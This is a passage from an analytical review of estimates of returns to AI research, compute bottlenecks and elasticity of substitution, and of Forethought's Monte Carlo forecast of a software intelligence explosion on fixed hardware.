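The gains were also very uneven over time. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. They describe long stretches of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Dividing one growth rate by another assumes steady progress, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical rate smooth enough for that. But if Gundlach's team is right, the average rate since 2012 depends mostly on one invention from 2017. A single event is not enough to estimate how often such inventions arrive or how much research each one takes.

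### What the laboratories put in

The input figures in Cunningham and colleagues come from several earlier studies.

Total staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2–3x a year between 2023 and 2025, and an estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI covering 2022 to 2024 gives the same range. These totals include people in sales, law and administration. If laboratories hired such people faster than researchers, the research workforce grew more slowly than total staff.

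*Chips.* The world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months. This is the rate for the whole industry, and the computing available for research at any one laboratory may have grown faster or slower.

OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments, meaning runs that did not directly produce a released model, and the rest for final training runs. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and in the OLMo 3 family of open models. Counting only the computing behind released models would therefore leave out most of the research input.

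*AI systems used for research.* Laboratories do not publish how much they spend on running their own models as research assistants. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at no more than 1 per cent. If total research compute also grew at 3.3x a year, the compute used by these assistants rose about 180-fold in those six months.

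As with chips and Stockfish, these counts leave out research done elsewhere. Google researchers invented the Transformer, and every leading laboratory has built on it. If outside research grew more slowly than the laboratories did, r is higher than the laboratories' own figures imply.

### Combining staff and chips into one input

To calculate r, a forecaster needs a single growth rate for research input. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the separate inputs, weighting each by the amount spent on that input.

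1. Assume that doubling every input doubles research effort. Any loss from duplicated work is then part of λ, so the index does not need to include it.
2. Assume that a laboratory divides its budget to get as much research as it can. An extra dollar must then buy the same amount of research whether it goes on staff or on chips, because otherwise the laboratory would move money from one to the other.
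3. If chips take two-thirds of the budget, 1 per cent more chips costs two-thirds of 1 per cent of the budget. Since every dollar buys the same amount of research, effort rises by two-thirds of 1 per cent as well.

The growth of research effort is therefore each input's share of spending times its growth rate, added together. The growth rates have to be continuous ones, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. If staff grow 2.5x a year and chips 3.3x, the rates are ln 2.5 = 0.92 and ln 3.3 = 1.19. The shares are uncertain, but a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Giving the other two-thirds to chips:

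(1/3 × 0.92) + (2/3 × 1.19) = 1.10

This equals growth of 3.0x a year. The second step is the weak one, because laboratories cannot always get the chips or good researchers they want. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even then, the shares show what a laboratory believes each input is worth.

Subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending gives the same number. Bloom and colleagues did this when they divided research budgets by wages. For AI laboratories, wages alone would be a poor price index, because computing gets cheaper every year while pay does not. Dividing by wages would greatly understate how much research a budget spent mostly on chips buys. No existing price index fits this mixture of computing and labor.

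### The values of r that follow

The table shows different estimates of efficiency growth divided by the growth of research input. It is illustrative because the figures come from different periods and the spending shares are approximate. The third column uses the combined rate of 1.10, and the last uses only staff growth, which is 2.5x a year.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Basis | r with staff and chips | r with staff only |
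|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues, typical notable models of 2023 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.5x | Whitfill and others, all stages | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10x | Anson Ho in 2026, all stages | 2.1 | 2.5 |

In four of the five rows, the choice of output series determines whether r is above or below 1. In the remaining row, at 3x, the choice of inputs determines it. There, r is 1.2 with staff alone and 0.997, effectively 1, when chips are added. With chips included, small changes to the inputs can move r above or below 1. It would be 1.07 if staff grew 2x a year and 0.95 if they grew 3x.

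The statistical uncertainty in a single study is enough to leave unclear whether r is above or below the threshold. Even if the input figures are exactly right, the 5-to-14-month interval that Ho and colleagues reported gives values of r from 1.5 (at 5 months) to 0.5 (at 14 months).

The spending shares affect r much less, because staff and chips have grown at fairly similar rates. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) infers from American industry statistics that computers and other capital account for only about 20 per cent of research output, and people for the rest. Using 20 per cent instead of two-thirds as the share for chips raises r in the 3x row only to 1.13.

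Douglas and Verstyuk's measure of output makes a bigger difference. Their index of results on thousands of machine-learning tests doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Dividing that growth rate by the same input growth would give an r of about 0.2. But a doubling of the index does not mean that a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on its chips, so this r cannot be compared with the threshold of 1.

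Two problems with timing affect every row. The first is that the studies by Gundlach's team and by Ho and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022. If research input grew more slowly in the 2010s, the r for those years was higher than the table suggests. The second is the error that made simple division so misleading for Stockfish, where efficiency was still benefiting from an early burst of progress. This error should be smaller here because, for a given λ, the effect of the starting point fades at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research input, and the laboratories' input has grown about five times as fast as Stockfish's tests.

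The ratio of growth rates used to measure r is least reliable when AI systems start to take over research work, and coding assistants may soon distort it. Suppose they came to account for 20 per cent of research spending and their use grew tenfold a year, while staff and chips kept their old growth rates. Research input would then grow by 3.8x a year instead of 3.0x. If efficiency still grew at 3x a year for a while, the measured r would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, even though research had not become harder.

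All the figures in the table also come from years when the numbers of chips and staff grew together, so they do not show whether extra AI researchers could make progress without more computing power for experiments.

### Data that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that laboratories could take and share. Those that bear on r are:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training, because estimates of recent efficiency growth depend on it;
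- efficiency gains at several model sizes, which would separate new algorithms from the effect of larger computers;
- staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers;
- computing used for experiments, by research area and over time;
- computing used to run AI systems that do research;
- total research spending, with a price index that the laboratory constructs for its own mix of inputs.

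Measuring efficiency growth more precisely would narrow the range of r the most. Raising the estimate of that growth from 1.5x to 10x a year multiplies r by more than five, while leaving chips out of the inputs raises r by a fifth. A laboratory could measure the growth by using its current methods to match the performance of several of its own older models, small and large, and recording how much less computing each match took than the original model. It could publish those ratios without revealing the methods.

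## Staff and experimental compute: can more AI researchers make up for fixed hardware?

The estimates of r for language models come from years when labs were adding both staff and chips. They may not hold in a software intelligence explosion, where only the supply of AI researchers would grow.

AI laboratories use chips to train new models, to run AI systems that help with research, and to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list a possible shortage for each use. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it is less clear whether it also lets laboratories test more ideas on those chips. Most of the argument is therefore about experimental compute, the computing power used for tests.

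### How well one input replaces another

Economists model this kind of problem with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute and L is research labour by people or AI systems. F is the resulting research effort, which replaces I in the Jones equation. The constant α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) describes how well labour and compute substitute for each other.

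Economists often convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The table starts with one unit of each input, weights them equally, and then increases only labour. It shows the factor by which research effort rises.

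| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so output approaches a ceiling set by the compute term alone. With ρ at −0.2, that ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

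In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applied this formula directly to the speed of software progress. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers could speed up progress only about 30-fold. He was answering researchers at Epoch AI, who had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that, at this value, an acceleration would end before software efficiency had risen tenfold.

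Forethought gives such borrowed estimates little weight. Many come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI workers might reorganise research in days or weeks, but this would not help much if new ideas still needed testing at full scale.

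The ceiling also depends on α. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the cost of developing a model, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

Acceleration can end long before research reaches a ceiling. If labour and compute have equal weights, 1 per cent more labour at first raises research effort by half a per cent, so r must exceed 2 for progress to speed up. This threshold stays at 2 if σ is 1, but if ρ is −0.2, it rises to 2.6 after a tenfold increase in labour and to 5 after a thousandfold increase.

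The long-run conditions come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and in the notation of the Jones equation they are:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − α) must be above 1. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, r must be above 3, which is higher than any of the values calculated from laboratory staff and chips.
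- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

### Two opposite estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2023. They assumed that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. Its response to changing prices then reveals σ:

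log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They used the cost of renting chips as the price of compute. They let the constant differ between laboratories to allow for lasting differences in how each one works.

In their second version, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. They measured this by dividing research compute by training compute. As models grow, each experiment needs more chips, so its price can rise even while computing gets cheaper. The equation therefore also includes training compute.

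| Data | σ for compute and labour | σ for frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The elasticity σ cannot be below zero in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of frontier experiments grew too.

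The two versions give conflicting results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Laboratories bought far more compute per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labour. But they also kept paying for frontier-sized experiments as the price rose, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either answer. If the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, but σ falls from 2.58 to −0.10. The second version relies more on their weakest data. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute also enters both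 sides of the equation, so the second version's very close fit is poor evidence for it.

The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments that year. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative results as "qualitatively similar", although one estimate of σ in the first column is 0.89, which is below 1. That value would still leave plenty of room for acceleration at first, since the ceiling with equal weights would be above 300-fold.

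The σ of 0.61 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures how well different research tasks can replace one another. It does not measure how well researchers can replace experimental compute, which the model leaves out.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The most important reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms let the same hardware run more experiments. Forethought argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If the same chips can also run twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double. Research effort then doubles for any value of σ, and the threshold returns to r = 1.

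The two kinds of efficiency may not improve together, because a method that lets AI researchers run on less compute may not reduce the compute needed for the training runs in their experiments. If σ is below 1, whichever input grows more slowly will eventually limit research.

Frontier-sized experiments are a harder problem. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of experimental compute and its best model takes 100 units to train, which is enough for ten full-sized tests. If efficiency doubles, it could run 20 tests on models as good as the old one. But if it uses another 100 units to train a better model, it can still run only ten tests at the new frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that this is why algorithmic progress cancels out of their count of frontier experiments. The laboratory could avoid the problem for a while by training its existing model with less compute instead of training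 a better one.

Forethought replies that if frontier-sized experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it did not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so fewer experiments of that size were possible. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because laboratories were also hiring quickly and the extra staff could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

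Cheaper experiments would also lower the first of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. The effective price of an experiment would have fallen faster than chip rental prices, so laboratories would have responded less strongly to each price cut than the estimate implies. For example, if algorithmic efficiency grew as fast as the ratio of wages to compute prices, the corrected σ would fall from 2.58 to about 1.8, still above 1.

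### Testing ideas on small models

AI researchers might not need frontier-sized tests if tests on small models gave the right answer. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with only 4 million parameters follow scaling laws. Earlier researchers often missed this because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When Lourie's team tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

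This kind of search suits a laboratory with plenty of labour and few chips. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, 256 runs at 4 million parameters take about 6 per cent of the compute of one run at 268 million, the largest size in the study. The team used its method to test which of two positions for the normalisation layers in a Transformer works better, a question that had taken the field years to settle. It found that one position works better as models grow. But exact predictions for larger models quickly became unreliable, because small errors compound.

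Other developers have predicted results over much larger gaps. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. The paper also notes that only larger-scale experiments can confirm such a prediction.

New algorithms developed on very small models sometimes work on larger ones. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible and then spread widely, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But METR also notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to learn how a new training method performs on a frontier model.

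Small tests can also understate an idea's value. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale. A small test would still have shown that lead, but researchers could discard an idea that does worse than the alternative at small scale and better at large scale.

Even reliable small tests might only postpone the bottleneck. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but if its chips are fixed, the number then stops growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore find that a constant reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep increasing the number of experiments, AI researchers would have to learn from experiments that each use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute.

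### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could also waste less compute. Forethought expects them to have better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey cited in the note, eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as the top employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times. A sceptic would reply that these savings run out, because once every test is well chosen, harder ideas still need more tests and progress slows.

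Current AI agents are not very good at rationing compute. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents working on language-model training normally get three full runs of a 345-million-parameter model. When the testers let five agents divide the compute for two of those runs among experiments of any size, results generally got worse. METR gave agents continuous access to four chip servers while they tried to speed up GPT-2 training, and experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts, though METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this skill separately from coding by having one AI system choose and interpret experiments within 40 hours of chip time while another writes the code.

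Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings that it finds implausibly low. It also argues that progress needs only one route that avoids heavy computing, such as better tools built around existing models. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. These estimates are judgements, and Forethought describes its note as rough.

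### Experiments that could settle the question

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025, in a newsletter listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that historical data had told forecasters most of what it could. They proposed experiments of three kinds:

- Train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to see how much progress came from data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers.
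- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of the first kind. The team trained small models using public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The team warns that data quality may matter less for large models, and that much of the value of new recipes is that they make large training runs possible at all.

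Ho and Whitfill thought a large role for data could make an explosion less likely. According to the article, Ryan Greenblatt replied that automated researchers could simply train models on different data and see which did best. Those tests would need chips, and it is less clear that they can be small. Lourie and colleagues kept the data fixed and expect research on data to need other methods. In their tests, one of the text collections, the Pile, did worse than an older and much smaller one, although they expect it to do better at larger scale.

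For the second kind of experiment, *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment where researchers can change an AI agent's budget while keeping everything else the same. The agent has to divide the budget between producing data, training models and evaluating them. Randomly assigned budgets would give much better evidence than existing records of how agents use compute. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), for example, runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher even when the agent and model were the same (a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs). But the agents decided how much to use, and some may have used more because their search was already going well.

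Measuring σ would also require changing the amount of labour, probably by a very large factor. With equal weights, ten times the labour raises research effort 3.2-fold if σ is 1 and 2.8-fold if σ is 0.83, a difference that a noisy trial could easily miss. With a thousand times the labour, the increases are 32-fold and 10-fold. A trial could increase labour that much far more easily with AI agents than with people.

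The third kind of experiment is the hardest for outsiders. Ho and Whitfill note that testing an algorithm at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Leading laboratories have that much, but each full-sized test would occupy chips they could otherwise use for their next model.

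## The Forethought forecast: from a returns estimate to years of progress

Tom Davidson has spent several years turning estimates of r into forecasts of AI progress. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), he thanked Carl Shulman for introducing many of the core ideas. Davidson's main measure was the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100 per cent, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He also reported effects on economic growth but gave them less emphasis, because a shortage of physical capital can hold back output even when cognitive labour is abundant. In his model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if capital and technology stayed the same.

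The 2023 model covered spending on AI, chip research and partial automation as well as software. In March 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth asked a narrower question for Forethought: would software progress speed up by itself if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware?

They first estimated how fast software improves. For language models, they considered two trends. The pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, and the cost of running a model of given quality halves every 3.6 months, though part of that fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles every six months for both training and running models.

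Forethought's researchers had no matching count of language-model researchers, so they based r mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for computer vision and other software. They also made a rough check using algorithms of every kind. The typical family of algorithms had improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. They warned readers to be especially sceptical of this figure.

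After allowing for gains that efficiency figures leave out, Eth and Davidson put r at 1 to 4 and concluded it was probably above 1. But that estimate applies to years when hardware was growing. For fixed hardware they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, a range centred on the threshold. They still thought an acceleration was "at least decently likely".

### How Davidson reached an r of 1.2

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this range into a single central estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (August 2025). They started with computer vision and made five adjustments.

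| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI systems more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software advances | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

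The first adjustment changes what counts as a doubling of software. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a more capable model with the same chips. Davidson and Houlden asked how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful for research as that improvement in capability. They assumed that each doubling of training efficiency was worth 2 doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments had suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity about 2.5.

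The second covers fine-tuning, better prompts and the software tools built around a model. Some of these let a model think faster, but they may have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

The remaining adjustments lower r. Fixed hardware means fewer new experiments, but Davidson and Houlden made only a modest cut for this, arguing that the most important experiments are as large as the leading models and that the number of those laboratories could run had not been growing anyway. Fixed hardware also ends the supply of new algorithms that work only on larger computers. To account for this, they multiplied r by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times for vision, nine months and 16 months.

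The final reduction in r accounts for software progress before full automation. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software was about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits. If r falls steadily from 1.7 to zero over that distance, it loses 0.17 with each order of magnitude. They expected about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so the result is close to the vision estimate it started from. It is also sensitive to individual choices. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for the value of better training gives about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5.

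Davidson and Houlden also estimated r without capability gains, counting only how efficiently models run. They got 1 to 2 and thought it still fairly likely that r was above 1. However, they did not apply the three downward adjustments that cut their main estimate by 70 per cent, from 4 to 1.2. The same cut here would leave r at 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

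### The other inputs

If r is 1.2, progress would speed up at first, but a forecast also requires a starting speed and a limit. Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when AI systems can provide 900 times the labour of a laboratory's human researchers, by replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast.

They looked at several estimates of how much this would speed up software progress:

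- Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply a 10-fold speed-up. When they estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28-fold.
- Work for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. They said 40 per cent, from which the scenario's forecasters worked out a 21-fold speed-up.
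- A version of the Jones equation gave 15-fold. Thirty times as many researchers contribute a factor of 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast contributes 5.5.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The Forethought researchers estimated the distance to the limits of software in two parts. They assumed that the first fully automated researchers would take 10²⁸ calculations to train, compared with about 10²⁴ for a person's lifetime of learning. This suggests that AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and they allowed for a range of 100 to a million times.

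They then listed ways to do better than human learning. They thought the largest gain, a factor of 10 to 100,000, could come from learning from more data, because people live too briefly to get enough for a brain of their size. Better-quality data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplying all the low guesses gives 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. They reduced the 14 to 10, partly because some gains might overlap. Adding the two parts puts the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

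The computing power used to train AI, adjusted for better algorithms, had recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden therefore count each tenfold increase as one year of AI progress. By that measure, software improvements could add 6 to 16 years of progress before reaching their limits.

### One run by hand

The simulation repeats a short calculation each time software doubles. The next doubling takes

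2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last one. This is the doubling-time rule from the Jones equation, with p in place of λ. Davidson and Houlden set λ to 0.6 and assume that researchers' thinking accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half. Only the thinking grows in this scenario, so p is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. They define r to include the same halving, which keeps the threshold at 1.

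After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. When software is halfway to the limit, measured in doublings, r is half its starting value.

To convert years of AI progress into software doublings, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability, and that it accounts for half of AI progress. One ordinary year of AI progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The median limit of 11 years of AI progress is 88 doublings away.

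With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes three-eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966 times as long, or about 11.0 days. By then, r has dropped by 1.2/88 to 1.186. Repeating these steps gives the following path.

| Doublings completed | r | Length of next doubling | Time since full automation | Equivalent AI progress |
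|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 months | 0 years |
| 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 2.7 months | 1 year |
| 16 | 0.98 | 8.6 days | 5.0 months | 2 years |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 months | 3 years |
| 32 | 0.76 | 13.8 days | 10.3 months | 4 years |
| 40 | 0.65 | 26.8 days | 15.1 months | 5 years |

Progress speeds up for less than five months, until r falls below 1. Even at its fastest, software doubles only about a third faster than on the first day. Most of the 4.4 years of progress in the first year comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback loop does little more than sustain the pace.

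### The results

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They drew the initial speed-up from 2 to 32, r from 0.4 to 3.6 and p from 0.15 to 0.6. For these three inputs, they gave equal chances to equal ratios, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32. They drew the distance to the limits evenly from 6 to 16 years.

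| AI progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds its main results to 60 and 20 per cent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In this forecast, a similar advance would start from AI systems that already match human researchers.

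Ten years of progress in one is much less likely because the limits must be more than ten years away, which has a 60 per cent chance in the simulation, and r must also stay high enough for progress to keep accelerating. One reader using the online version of the model found that holding r constant until software reached its limit raised the chance of ten years of progress in one to 33 per cent. The assumption that r declines along the way therefore removes almost half of these outcomes.

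The forecast holds hardware fixed. It also assumes that the laboratory never pauses to understand its new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks.

### Inputs set by judgement

Readers first questioned the estimated distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden guessed that better learning algorithms could beat the brain's by a factor of 3 to 30, and one critic asked why it could not be 300 or three million. Davidson answered that he had interviewed people with relevant expertise to get rough guesses and had others review the results. He agreed that this number was especially poorly grounded and that his range was probably too narrow. When he raised the upper limit for gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage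 points.

The same critic thought the elaborate presentation would make readers believe the forecast rested on more evidence than it did. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that writing it down lets others see his reasoning and try their own numbers. He had rounded the results and called the work a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He also removed the word "exactly" from an opening line about how big the explosion would be.

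His defence of the simulation is reasonable, but a simulation cannot make its inputs more certain. Davidson and Houlden say there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump. This follows directly from the range they chose for r, because a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 puts 58 per cent of the probability above 1. If they had centred the range on 0.8 and kept the same ratio between its ends, the chance would have been 40 per cent.

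### Forecasting beyond the data

The historical estimates of r come from adding more human researchers. Another reader doubted that these estimates apply to superhuman researchers, who might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could match.

Davidson accepted that greater intelligence would probably drive most of the progress. His method starts with the benefit of a small improvement in ability within the human range and assumes each further improvement of that size multiplies the pace of research by the same factor. It then converts the total into extra copies of an ordinary researcher and assumes that adding copies never stops helping. He called both steps unrealistic and hoped their errors would roughly cancel.

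His median inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute speeds up researchers about fourfold. A cross-check, based partly on a survey of laboratory staff, gave a 2.2-fold speed-up. If the lower figure is right, r is lower too.

The size of the predicted gains is another reason for caution. Davidson and Houlden note that the largest training-efficiency gain Epoch AI had reported was about 100-fold, for GPT-2 over three years. Their median estimate puts the limit 11 orders of magnitude away. Davidson conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because Epoch AI measured how much less compute developers needed to match an old model, while the forecast concerns how much better a model they could train with the same compute. There may be more room for gains of the kind the forecast concerns.

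Training data could also run short. Davidson and Houlden count better data as part of software, but much past progress came from text that already existed on the internet. AI researchers could not find another source like it, and Davidson called this one of the biggest weaknesses of the model. AI systems would have to produce their own data, though he thought they might target it much better at the skills they lacked.

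### Would progress fizzle out?

Training a leading model can take months, which might stop AI systems from improving themselves every few days. Eth and Davidson replied that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the laboratory could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

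Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. If software previously had to double five times before the pace doubled, it now had to double six times. The results hardly changed, partly because the same rule softens the slowdown once r is below 1, when training runs can get longer again.

Weaker AI systems might also use up many of the easy improvements before full automation. In another version of the simulation, the speed-up builds over five years. Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away, because their original inputs had already allowed for progress in those years. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 59 per cent, close to the main result, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. Davidson attributed the increase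 to the higher inputs. With the original inputs, the gradual version gives slower progress.

The shape of the decline in r is harder to test, because no historical record of AI software is long enough to show which shape is right. Davidson and Houlden assume a straight line, so an r that starts at 4 stays above 1 until software has covered three-quarters of the distance to its limits. Davidson acknowledged that r could fall below 1 much earlier, after software has improved by only a few orders of magnitude, in which case the forecast is too aggressive. r could also stay near its starting value until software almost reaches the limit.

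Davidson and Houlden also set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute to 1, which rules out the compute ceiling that researchers at Epoch AI expect.

### The forecast with an r of 0.8

Changing one of Davidson's adjustments is enough to lower the starting r to 0.8, without a very pessimistic reading of the evidence. He lowers r from 4 to 3 to account for experimental compute no longer growing. But his model attributes half of software progress to compute. If experimental compute had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, removing that growth would halve r to 2, and the last two adjustments would then bring it to 0.8. Davidson's smaller cut is right only if the experiments that matter had been growing more slowly than the number of researchers.

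The table repeats the hand-worked calculation with different starting values of r. The first three columns use an initial speed-up of 8. The last two show the initial speed-up needed to fit three years of AI progress into one, and how often the simulation, which uses a range from 2 to 32, produces a value at least that high.

| Starting r | AI progress in the first year | Time to make 3 years of progress | Speed-up needed for 3 years in one | Chance of that speed-up |
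|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1 years | 27 months | 18-fold | 21% |
| 1.0 | 3.1 years | 12 months | 7.8-fold | 51% |
| 1.2 | 4.4 years | 7.3 months | 4.9-fold | 68% |
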